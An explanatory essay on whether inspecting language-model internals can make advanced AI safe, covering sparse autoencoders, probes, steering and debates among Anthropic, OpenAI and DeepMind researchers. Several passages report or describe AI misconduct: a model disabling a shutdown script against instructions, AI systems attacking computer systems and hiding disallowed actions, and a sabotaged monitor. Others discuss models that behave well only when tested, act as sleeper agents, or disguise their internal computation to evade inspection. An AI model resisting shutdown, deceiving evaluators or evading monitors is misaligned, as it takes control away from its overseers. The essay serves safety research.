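# Can Interpretability Make Advanced AI Safe? What Inspecting a Model's Internals Can and Cannot Show

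## What it means to look inside an AI model, and what safety asks of it

Interpretability research explains an AI model's behaviour by examining its internals, meaning the numbers it stores and those it computes while it runs. Most of the work today concerns large language models, which power assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models take in text and produce more of it one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Researchers call the work *mechanistic* when it looks for the causal steps that lead from input to output. Many of them do it for safety, hoping that people who understand a system can keep it from doing harm. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), notes that many studies assume this link between understanding and safety, and that it remains "largely untested".

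### Why holding the weights is not enough

A language model is a long series of arithmetic operations. Its *weights* are the fixed numbers used in those operations. A large model has billions of them, and the developer has every one on disk, but nobody chose their values. The developer chose the form of the arithmetic, the training text, and a procedure that starts with random weights and repeatedly adjusts them to make the model slightly better at predicting the next token. The resulting weights work, but they come with no comments, variable names or design document.

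*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) states that developers design the training process but, in almost all cases, do not understand the mechanisms it produces. "You're sort of growing it," Alex Mallen of the safety organisation Redwood Research said in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* in September 2026. The interpretability team at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, concedes of AI models on the front page of its *Transformer Circuits Thread* that "nobody really knows how they work internally".

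Researchers can see every weight in a model and still not understand the procedure it carries out. In one toy case, researchers trained a small transformer (the network design behind most current language models) to do modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, on which 9 + 5 makes 2. A person would add the numbers and subtract 12. The network learned a method that uses Fourier transforms, which turn numbers into combinations of waves. Sharkey and colleagues report that researchers made sense of this method only in retrospect.

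### Features, circuits and the tools that find them

When text goes in, the model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through many layers, each of which reads it and adds something to it. After layer $\ell$ the list is

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (a_k + m_k)$$

where $h_0$ is the list for the bare token, $a_k$ is what layer $k$ adds by bringing in information from other tokens (attention), and $m_k$ is what it adds by further processing at the same token, through simple units known as neurons. These temporary numbers are *activations*. The weights stay the same from one input to the next, and the activations change.

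In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, the unfinished sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model produced "Austin". The answer alone cannot show whether the model first identified the state as Texas or repeated a phrase from its training text.

A *feature* is a pattern in the activations that stands for something recognisable. On the Dallas prompt, Lindsey and colleagues found features for Dallas, for Texas and for the idea of a capital. Researchers usually treat a feature as a direction $\phi_i$ in the space of activations, so that $h \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i$, where $\alpha_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ on a given input. This approximation holds for some concepts but not others.

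*Superposition* is the hypothesis that a model represents more features than it has neurons, so that "Texas" has no neuron to itself. A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions at right angles, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. A network can use those directions for features with only a little interference, provided that few features are active at once. A single neuron would then respond to several unrelated features. In the best-known example, a neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

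A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, smaller network used to undo such packing. It rewrites the activations as a long list of candidate features, almost all of them at zero, and then rebuilds the original activations from that list. Ideally, "Texas" and "capital" come out as separate entries. The rebuilding loses a good deal of information. When researchers ran GPT-4 on activations rebuilt by a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features, it predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computation, according to Sharkey and colleagues. For the Dallas prompt, Lindsey and colleagues used a related tool with 30 million features, which imitates what the neurons compute.

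A *probe* starts from the concept instead. A researcher who wants to know where a model represents Texas collects the model's activations on texts about Texas and on other texts, then trains a small classifier, often just a weighted sum $w \cdot h + b$, to tell the two sets of activations apart.

A *circuit* is a set of features or components and the causal links between them. In the Dallas case, the "Dallas" features activate the "Texas" features, which combine with the "capital" features to activate those that lead to the output "Austin". The model also has a shortcut straight from Dallas to Austin, so it was both working through the intermediate step and associating the two cities directly.

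*Steering* means changing the activations while the model runs, for instance by adding a multiple of a direction $v$, so that $h$ becomes $h + \alpha v$. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Texas" features and switched on the "California" features they had found with a similar sentence about Oakland. The model then produced "Sacramento".

In the autumn of 2026, researchers were actively disputing whether superposition accurately describes neural networks. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay for the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argued that researchers had misread the early evidence, which came from flawed network designs and weak tools. Cammarata roughly estimates that 90% of neurons in one open model have one main function, if their positive and negative activations are counted separately. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu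 and colleagues, 2026) had already found that neurons are as compact a set of units as the output of sparse autoencoders. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer.

Even an economical description can involve many neurons. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that keeping only the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons in selected parts of one model raised its prediction error by just 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measures how many neurons 23 open models need to stay within the same increase in error. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. If neurons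 are legible after all, researchers can do without the second network and the errors it introduces, but they would still have many neurons to read, and more in larger models.

### What inspection adds to testing

People usually judge a model by *behavioural testing*, which means choosing inputs and looking at the outputs. This is fast and cheap, covers many cases, and needs no access to the internals. But a model can give the right answer through the wrong mechanism. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that identified fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. Such a model would do well on anglers' photographs, but there would be little reason to trust it on photographs of fish in the sea. Testing also cannot show that a model lacks an ability, only that it has one. And some models recognise that they are probably being tested (*evaluation awareness*) and behave accordingly.

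Inspection might catch a problem, but reading something in a model's activations is weaker evidence than it looks. A probe that detects Texas without error shows that information about Texas is present, but not that the model uses it. The information may be left over from earlier processing, with no later layer reading it. The probe may also have picked up something correlated with Texas, and a sufficiently flexible probe can find a pattern in noise.

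*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 warning in neuroscience. Researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found brain regions that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures, because the standard analysis of the day did not correct for the number of comparisons it made. Méloux and colleagues point out that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can give plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. One precaution is to train the same probe on random labels and count only how much more accurate the original probe is.

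Better evidence comes from changing the model's features and observing the effect. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model produced the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, it produced words that were not capitals. Together with the switch to Sacramento, these results are good evidence that the step through Texas is real and partly determines the answer, since a model that was only reciting would have kept producing "Austin".

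Even this kind of evidence has gaps. If a researcher deletes the information that a probe reads and behaviour stays the same, the model may have a second copy elsewhere. Steering may work by disturbing several features at once, some of them unknown to the researcher. The Dallas circuit is also one of the successes. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even there they believe they captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. That is a fine start for science, but whether it is useful for safety depends on what safety requires, and people who say that interpretability will make AI safe have meant quite different things by that claim.

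### Four claims about safety

In an online exchange in October 2019, Wei Dai, a cryptographer who also writes about AI risk, complained of a wave of optimism about interpretability that nobody seemed to have thought through. One proposal was to turn a trained network back into readable code and have people give feedback on its reasoning during training, which Dai considered impractically expensive. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that whether the optimism is justified depends on what one expects. He said that someone who foresees a sudden jump in AI abilities, or who wants a proof of safety, should not look to interpretability. If progress is gradual, he thought it sensible to rely on ordinary engineering practice, which usually works and obviously includes inspection tools. He added that this holds only if a single failure is not fatal, since engineering achieves high reliability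 but never perfection.

Dai countered with the example of social media recommendation systems, which remain in use although many people think they are harmful. Shah called that a failure of social coordination and said the engineering had succeeded if it let people notice the problem before a catastrophe. Dai conceded that optimism about *noticing* problems seemed reasonable, but said the original complaint was about people who expected interpretability to *solve* alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend.

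"Solving" can mean removing a fault after finding it, showing that no serious fault remains, or showing that the model will keep behaving well in situations unlike any it has encountered. Together with noticing a fault, these make four different claims, and evidence for one can provide very little support for another.

Noticing a problem is the least demanding task for inspection. A single genuine find proves it possible, even without a causal explanation, since an alarm for deceptive intent only has to go off at the right time. Showing that people should rely on inspection requires more evidence. Investigators who do not know beforehand what is wrong with a model must find the problem without raising so many false alarms that they obscure it. They must also do better than they would have with behavioural tests and the same amount of effort.

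Showing that a fault has been removed requires comparing the model before and after the repair. The fault has to be gone on inputs that weren't used in the repair, it has to stay gone when somebody tries to bring it back, and the model's other abilities have to survive. A lower score on a test of the fault is not enough. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined methods for making models "unlearn" hazardous knowledge about cyberattacks and found that most of them appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Inspection worked well there for detecting failed repairs, but that doesn't show it can produce successful ones. Barez and colleagues stress that finding the mechanism behind a behaviour does not automatically give anyone reliable control over it.

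The claim that no serious fault remains covers everything in the model, so even many searches that find nothing may not establish it. Barez and colleagues imagine a safety team that reports finding no circuit for deception after examining 30% of a model's computation. The circuit may lie in the other 70%. If the team searched a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of the model, the reconstruction may also have left the circuit out. Establishing the claim requires either an explanation that covers nearly all of the computation or a limit on how much harm the unexplained part could do. Both require a definition of "serious fault" precise enough to check. Barez and colleagues list verifying that a model lacks an ability among the tasks that most need mechanistic analysis, because behavioural tests cannot do it, but partial explanations are worst at showing that something is absent.

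A model could pass even that check and still go wrong in a novel situation, if the definition of a fault did not cover that failure. The natural evidence here is that researchers can use the internal explanation alone to predict what the model will do with a new kind of input, and are right more often than someone who extrapolates from its past behaviour. Sharkey and colleagues adopt a definition of understanding that sets this standard, the ability to predict what a network will do "even on arbitrary inputs", but also accepts success at other practical goals instead. The Dallas circuit falls short of the predictive standard. It explains why the model ends one sentence with "Austin", but not what the model would do for a user who lives in Dallas, Georgia.

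Shah's two conditions largely determine how many of the four claims safety needs. If progress is gradual and failures are survivable, noticing and removing faults could be enough, because developers can repair the faults they find and learn from the ones they miss. But if a single failure could be final, someone has to establish beforehand that no serious fault remains and that good behaviour will carry over to untested situations.

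What the unexplained part of a model is like also matters. Another participant in the 2019 exchange suggested that an explanation with a small error rate might be good enough, much as engineers can build bridges without quantum mechanics. Their simpler physics is slightly wrong, but a bridge does not exploit the errors. On reflection, the same participant allowed that a trained model sometimes might exploit errors in the explanation, and that naive use of inspection tools can then fail.

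## The case that understanding internals can make AI safe

Gaps in an explanation matter most when a model is deceiving people on purpose. The most ambitious hopes for interpretability start from the same case, because a deceptive model would also defeat ordinary testing. The argument goes like this:

1. A model that is able to deceive people can pass any behavioural test.
2. Some computation inside the model must produce the deception.
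3. People can understand that computation, given good enough tools.
4. Therefore, inspecting the internals can catch what tests miss.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, gave the best-known version of this case in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025). He compares testing a model for deceit to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. You might learn something from how they answer, but you would not rely on it.

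### Where critics get off

Testers can also read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, which ought to make deception harder. But this check seems to be getting weaker. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Jack Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

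Charbel-Raphaël (2023), in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, doubted that inspection was the way to find deception. In a later review of that essay, Charbel-Raphaël, who co-founded the French Center for AI Safety, pointed out that the first major audits of deceptive abilities used prompts and behavioural analysis, and maintained that this approach is still much simpler. This amounts to denying, at least for current models, that deception gets past behavioural tests. The record supports that view, but it covers only models that were caught, so it is weak evidence about a model good enough to avoid detection. Still, no one has shown that a deceptive model could pass "any behavioural test". A model has to recognise a test to behave differently during it, and testers can try to make their tests harder to recognise.

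Hardly anyone denies that deception must come from some computation in the model, since a model's output is calculated from its weights and input. But that computation may not be active when someone inspects the model. Charbel-Raphaël gives the example of a "sleeper agent", a model that researchers have trained to misbehave only when a particular trigger appears. On this view, a sparse autoencoder trained on text without the trigger would find no feature for deception in the model's activations, even though the weights would contain the bad behaviour.

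Most objections are to the claim that people can understand the computation. One reader of *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, an essay discussed below, objected that the world is very detailed, that AI systems inherit much of this detail, and that no human can hold all of it in mind. Answering a single question about a model doesn't avoid the problem, because to be certain of the answer, you would have to show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model overturns it. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that the interpretability team at Google DeepMind had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving particular safety problems directly.

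A reader could also accept all three premises and still doubt the conclusion. Charbel-Raphaël distinguishes between knowing about lies, being capable of lying, and actually lying. A feature for deception might be active only because the model is processing a crime novel.

### Amodei's target for 2027

Amodei wants the equivalent of a brain scan for AI that would very likely find many kinds of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power and vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards). Developers would scan a model, train it further to fix any problems, and scan it again. Such a scan might also settle whether the danger is real. Amodei wrote in 2025 that nobody had solid real-world evidence of models deceiving people to gain power, and he thought interpretability was the most likely source of a "smoking gun".

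In the essay, Amodei would "bet strongly" that interpretability will become a reliable way to diagnose problems, even in very advanced AI, within five to ten years. But he also thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, so he set Anthropic the earlier goal that by 2027 "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems". To gain time, he proposed more research, rules requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, and controls on chip exports to China. He thought the export controls might give democracies a lead of a year or two, some of which they could spend on interpretability.

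A tool that met this target would be very useful for detecting faults, but it wouldn't show that a model has none. The target covers only "most" problems, and a well-hidden deception could easily be among the rest. Amodei does not present interpretability as the only safeguard.

The scan would also need protection from training. Training might reward a model for appearing aligned, so Amodei wants interpretability to work like exam questions that the student never sees in advance. Developers should be very hesitant to train a model directly on the tools' output, because that output would stop being independent evidence. Even using it to decide how to adjust training leaks a little information each time.

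By December 2026, Anthropic's own interpretability team had changed its priorities. Lindsey writes that the team used to focus mainly on a long-term plan to understand models fully by breaking them into components, but over the past year it moved towards work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions, and someone has to find out why. This work still serves Amodei's goal of detecting problems, but the team is no longer mainly pursuing the complete account of a model's workings that he hoped a scan would provide.

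### Olah's four uses for understanding

Amodei credits much of this programme to Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who had earlier led an interpretability team at OpenAI. Olah hoped interpretability would do more than catch deception. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger described these hopes in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019) after long discussions with Olah, but warned that the account was his own interpretation.

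Olah put auditing first. Before releasing a model, developers would examine what it had learned, and if they found something dangerous they would discard the model and train another. To practise, Olah's team used an "auditing game". One researcher secretly changes a network, for example so that it labels any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another researcher tries to work out what changed using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's mistakes. Hubinger adds that audits could help quite a lot as long as the AI is not actively trying to deceive the tools. That is a large exception, because the argument from deception is about AIs that do try.

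The next benefit Olah expected was more deliberate design. Developers mostly try things and keep what scores well. If they understood why a model worked, they could also see how it might fail. He also expected attitudes to change. Someone who has only seen bridges made by piling up wood may not realise what could go wrong with a bigger one, but after seeing an engineer analyse a structure properly, they would notice when that analysis was missing.

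Olah's third use was to give a model feedback on how it reaches decisions, much as a teacher asks students to show their work. People would reward the model for reaching the right decision for the right reasons. Olah and co-authors had already recognized that the model might learn to look good when inspected with the tool. Amodei later warned against this practice for high-stakes models.

The last use, which Olah called "microscope AI", was to learn from models without letting them act. A developer would train a network to predict data, then read out what it had learned and leave the decisions to people. Applied to Google Translate, this would mean extracting the system's knowledge of language rather than using it to translate. Olah thought such systems were unlikely to compete with AI agents, which take actions themselves, and mostly bet on the other three uses. The closest to a success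 is work by Schut and colleagues (2023), who found new chess concepts inside the game-playing system AlphaZero and taught them to skilled players. Charbel-Raphaël praises the paper, but notes that AlphaZero is itself an agent and expects future general-purpose systems to teach people such concepts directly.

All four uses depend on how readable models stay as they improve. Olah believed that, with enough effort, people could turn a network into faithful, readable code, perhaps as long as the Linux kernel. Very simple models are easy to read. Olah suggested that somewhat larger ones are muddled because they lack the capacity to express the full concepts they need. Still better models have clearer concepts. Olah's example was the image network InceptionV1, which was easier to interpret than the older AlexNet. Olah expected concepts to keep getting clearer until models reached about human-level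 ability, and then to stay clear but become alien to us. Hubinger hoped that overseers with AI assistance could still understand models past that point. Without that assistance, models would become harder to read as they became more dangerous.

### Listing every feature

Charbel-Raphaël also associates Olah with the hope of "enumerative safety", in which researchers would list every feature in a model and check that none is dangerous. If this worked, it would support the claim that no serious fault remains.

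Charbel-Raphaël's 2023 essay was dismissive of enumerative safety. The later review was less dismissive because sparse autoencoders had worked surprisingly well, and it said that enumerative safety "could represent an endgame for interpretability". Serious objections remain, though. Autoencoders lose information, some features may be spread over several layers or exist only during a computation, and some may be concepts that no human has. A list of individual features may also fail to reveal behaviour that emerges when they act together.

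The lists of features are also incomplete. Amodei reports that Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but believes that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, so the list covers at most about 3% of them. Researchers would also need a rule for deciding which features are dangerous, because a feature that recognises lies could help a model either tell lies or avoid them.

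### Why aim for full understanding?

Despite these difficulties, Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, argued against giving up the larger aim and settling for tools that work well enough on particular problems. He presented this as a personal opinion in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025).

Gao's first reason is an analogy with debugging. A programmer can look for a bug by making the program print a few values as it runs, but each run gives only a small and possibly misleading clue. A debugger lets the programmer stop the program and inspect its state, which often reveals several wrong assumptions at once. Gao expects a similar gain from inspecting a model's internals when its behaviour can't distinguish between two hypotheses, such as that it is honest or that it is scheming.

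The second reason is that future AI will probably look very different from today's models. If developers know why a safety method works, they can better predict which changes would break it. If they only know that it works, it may stop working without warning. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) quotes a 2021 paper in which Elhage and colleagues already hoped that reverse-engineering might even help people anticipate safety problems in models not yet built.

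Gao also thinks researchers can measure progress towards full understanding. They can replace a model's activations with the ones their explanation predicts and see how much worse the model performs, or disable everything outside a proposed circuit and see whether the behaviour remains. Gao admits that every existing technique scores zero on the strongest such tests, so researchers use weaker ones. On those, the explanations have become much simpler. In 2022, a well-known circuit for choosing the right name to complete a sentence contained over two dozen attention heads, with more than 1,500 channels in total. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons.

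An important limitation is that the team trained new models from scratch to have few connections, instead of explaining existing ones. Gao guesses that the method could extend to existing models and proposes a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, as a milestone. That would still be very far from explaining GPT-6, and Gao accepts that full understanding may be impossible. A sympathetic reader replied that it is still worth trying because a partial tool is useful only for a limited time. When developers use a signal to improve a model, they also encourage behavior that the signal doesn't detect. Someone who understands the fault itself could correct its cause.

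Goodfire wants to go further and use this understanding during training. It has a commercial stake in the argument. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI has held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or a partnership.

Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* uses the example of training a model on mathematics written in the style of a pirate. The model gets better at mathematics and also starts to talk like a pirate. Goodfire estimates how much the text would affect each feature $i$ by calculating

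$$s_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_{i,t}\,(\phi_i \cdot g_t)$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens, $\alpha_{i,t}$ is the feature's strength at token $t$, $\phi_i$ is its direction, and $g_t$ is the gradient, which records how small changes to the activations there would change the training error. The scores show that the text affects features for pirate speech as well as for mathematics. A developer could then keep the mathematics and reject the pirate. Simply deleting the pirate directions from the update fails, because the model finds another way to learn the style. Goodfire says that subtler algorithms can avoid this. In the longer term, it imagines a language model with a written constitution deciding what another model should learn from each example.

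This seems to spoil the test that Amodei wanted to keep out of training. Goodfire proposes training with one set of interpretability techniques and testing with another. It also reports an encouraging experiment in which it rewarded a model according to a probe for hallucinations (things a model makes up), but ran the probe on a frozen copy of the model. Hallucinations fell, and after billions of tokens of training the probe could still detect them in the trained model. This is good evidence against the view that training on a probe always ruins it. However, deception is a harder case, and two techniques that read the same activations may miss the same things. Goodfire says its current methods shape relatively simple behaviours.

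When Charbel-Raphaël demanded a detailed plan, the AI researcher Richard Ngo replied that this is the wrong way to judge new science. Nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before knowing what it was, and Galileo would have struggled to justify astronomy on practical grounds. Ngo thinks interpretability is worth pursuing because it is the best bet for a principled understanding of deep learning, and that safety by design requires knowing what goes on inside the network. Ngo did agree that too many junior researchers were probably working on it. Ngo's argument is a strong reason to fund the research, but it gives little reason to rely on it by any particular date. That matters because Amodei's case depends on winning a race, and electricity took a long time to become useful.

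### New evidence that networks are readable

Understanding a model's computation looks more plausible than it did a few years ago. In 2023, an OpenAI project started by Nick Cammarata found that only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons were interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Cammarata, now at Goodfire, reported in October 2026 that the prospects for understanding both image and language models had improved.

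The image result concerns InceptionV1. Researchers had once found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata retrained it with ordinary design improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and judged 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. Smaller networks had coarser concepts rather than neurons that combined unrelated things. For example, a smaller network had one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one had several neurons for particular kinds.

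The estimate that 90% of neurons have one main job comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model made by Alibaba. Another 7% or so had two related jobs, and Cammarata's team did not yet understand 2–4%. These numbers depend on judgements about how many weak activations to count and what to call a single job, and Cammarata warns against treating them as precise. Some neurons look arbitrary until one sees how they developed during training. One that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

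Tigges and colleagues relied less on judgement. They had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons in a related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and tested whether the descriptions could be used to make correct predictions. Given a description, another model distinguished passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, though this is a fairly easy contrast. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its activity with activity simulated from its description. In cases where the neuron had been strongly active, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage.

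At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap studied what neurons add to a model's output, and tested their ideas by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. For example, one neuron in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by when it is active, the neuron seems to respond to unrelated things, but it makes the same contribution in both cases. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so knowledge can be readable even when it is spread across many neurons.

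In the second part of their work, Shone and Dunlap found that readable neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, although steering models with these neurons works about as well as trained methods.

Other researchers doubt that the new results change much. Chris Potts of Stanford University thinks Cammarata's essay is little more than a hunch and makes the underlying problems no easier, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. ARC is nevertheless trying to find mechanistic explanations of networks and use them to detect and correct misalignment. Its returning executive director calls this "an ambitious bet" in *Returning to ARC*.

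Hilton's figure and Cammarata's could both be roughly right, because they measure different things. A researcher can know what most neurons represent and still understand very little of what they do together. inneratom-ai found that the largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 neurons on each token to keep its predictions nearly unchanged. Even if each had a clear and correct label, someone looking for deception would still have to work out what the combination was doing.

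## The case for interpretability as one safeguard among several

A partial reading of a model's internals is worth having if it helps a safety team find some faults that its other checks miss, so the team may not need to know what all of the model's neurons are doing together. On this view, inspection adds useful evidence, but neither it nor any other method now available will make anyone highly confident that an advanced AI is safe.

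Neel Nanda, who runs the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, once believed that interpretability was the only realistic route to highly reliable safeguards for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. By high reliability he meant, loosely, a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. In May 2025, a month after Amodei's essay appeared, he argued against that view in a personal capacity. He thought advocates of interpretability were applying a double standard. They rightly pointed out that a deceptive model can fake its outputs, but they didn't ask whether tools for reading its internals had problems just as deep.

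### Why Nanda stopped expecting high reliability

Nanda's most basic reason is that the tools leave out part of what a model computes, and researchers can misread the rest. In July 2025 he gave the podcast host Robert Wiblin an example. Researchers had edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When asked how to get there, the model gave directions to Rome, as if the edit had replaced the stored fact. Later work suggested that the edit had left the old fact in place and added a much stronger one. If someone mentioned the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the edited model could answer "Rome". The experiment did reveal something about how models store facts, but the obvious explanation was wrong.

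Such errors are hard to count because nobody has a verified account of what a large model computes. Researchers have to rely on indirect measures, such as how accurately a sparse autoencoder reconstructs a model's activations. A better score on one of these measures may not mean a more accurate explanation.

Proving that a model contains no deception is harder still. Nanda asks whether inspectors would need to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model before they could trust a search that found none. He suspects that models contain some clean, readable structure and a long tail of messy rules of thumb, and he guesses that important abilities, including deception, are in the clean part. If he is right, understanding only part of a model would be more reassuring than the percentage suggests. But a developer would need good evidence for this guess before relying on it.

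A model might also change in ways that defeat the tools. Nanda thinks that disguising internal computation is probably harder than faking an answer, but that a capable model could learn to do it. Barez and colleagues describe how a model could spread a computation over many components or hide information among unrelated signals. Each improvement in the tools would then create pressure for models to become harder to read, and this cycle has no obvious end.

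Nanda was not very confident in this forecast, mainly because AI systems might take over the research. He thought it reasonably likely that many AI systems would be doing research before superintelligence exists, and he did not feel able to predict what they would achieve. They might inspect every feature in a model one by one, or invent methods nobody has thought of. This no longer sounds far-fetched, since Tigges and colleagues have used AI agents to describe neurons.

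Extra labour from AI researchers, meaning AI systems that do research, would help most with the size of models. It would not provide known correct answers to check findings against, and people would have to trust the systems' reports. Nanda is therefore hopeful only about systems that are already aligned or controlled well enough for the job, so developers would first have to solve an easier version of the problem they want help with. He also suspects that such systems would do more good by overseeing other AIs directly than by doing interpretability.

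Nanda still thinks interpretability work is valuable. He told Wiblin that finding deceptive AI "mediumly reliably" would be incredibly helpful. AI systems that fall short of superintelligence could be very dangerous if nobody checks them, but they should be much easier to check than a superintelligence. For superintelligence, Nanda sees only three options: not building it, relying on AI researchers to find better safeguards, or deploying it without reliable ones and hoping for the best.

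### The pragmatic programme

Late in 2025, Nanda's team turned this view into a research programme with *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team dropped near-complete reverse-engineering as its own goal, though it still wants some researchers to pursue it. It did so because progress had been disappointing and because most existing tools explain how a model produces a single token, while many of the behaviours that now matter for safety unfold over long chains of written reasoning and many actions.

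A project now starts from a specific obstacle to making advanced AI go well, such as models behaving differently when they recognise a test. The team calls removing that obstacle a "North Star". Nobody can experiment on future models, so the researchers choose a "proxy task", which is measurable on a current model and should track progress towards the real goal. In this example, the task might be to stop one existing model from acting on its suspicion that it is being tested. They try the simplest methods first, including ones that ignore the internals, and use more elaborate ones only if those fail. They can still explore out of curiosity, but they aim to check after about two weeks whether the work is productive.

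The team's main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. In the usual alignment tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well in them. Anthropic's researchers compared the model's activations on a prompt about being in a test with its activations on a prompt about talking to a real user. When they subtracted the difference while the model ran, misaligned behaviour appeared in roughly 8% of cases. In his talk on the new programme, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) called such methods "incredibly stupid" and said that ambitious reverse-engineering had been useless for this purpose. Sparse autoencoders, on which his team had spent much of 2024, did no better than the simple subtraction.

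The 8% figure may be too high. The subtracted direction might have carried other concepts, and subtracting those might have caused some of the misbehaviour the researchers were trying to reveal. The DeepMind team doubts that this happened but considers it important to rule out. The result is therefore stronger evidence that the 0% figure was misleading than that the true rate is 8%.

In another case, the team could explain a model's behaviour without inspecting its internals. While solving maths problems, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished, even after an instruction to allow the shutdown. This looked like self-preservation, but the researchers read the model's written reasoning and concluded that it was confused about which instruction took priority. They tested this by stating in the prompt that the shutdown took priority over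 everything else, and the model then always complied.

The team wants to judge all interpretability work, including ambitious work, by whether its explanations lead to correct predictions or solve tasks. But success on a task can also be misleading. A lie detector that responds only when a model explicitly thinks "I should lie now" could get a perfect score on a test set and still miss strategic deception.

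In a companion piece, the Google DeepMind team describes one of its aims as "narrow incrimination rather than universal exoneration". If a model inserted a security flaw into the code that monitors it, investigators would want to know whether this was sabotage or a mistake, because the two call for very different responses. They can gather evidence about that one event without understanding the whole model. Nanda told Wiblin that it is also important to say when an alarming demonstration turns out to be harmless, so that decision-makers will listen when a demonstration does reveal a danger.

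*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a critical reply to the programme, objects that researchers will end up pursuing task scores instead of understanding. Interpretability takes a lot of resources, and if researchers always compare it with methods that need fewer, the projects that survive will be those that won the comparison, whether or not they explained anything. The DeepMind team accepts part of this. It answers "Maybe?" to the question of whether it is just giving up, and admits that its members disagree about how much undirected research the field needs. The objection is more serious for the long run, because winning on today's models is good evidence that a method helps now but does not answer Gao's worry about how long such methods will last.

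### How much does a second check add?

Nanda compares a portfolio of safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, but a fault gets through only where the holes line up. If a first check misses a share $m_1$ of all faults, and a second misses a share $m_{2|1}$ of the faults that got past the first, then the share that gets past both is

$$m_{\text{both}} = m_1 \times m_{2|1}$$

Suppose two checks each miss 10% of faults. If their misses are independent, the second also misses 10% of what the first missed, so together they miss 1%. If the second misses half of what the first missed, together they miss 5%, though each still misses only 10% alone. If they miss the same faults, the second check adds nothing.

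The difference grows as more checks are added. Three independent checks of this quality would catch 99.9% of faults. If each check after the first missed half of the remaining faults, it would take eight checks in total to catch as many.

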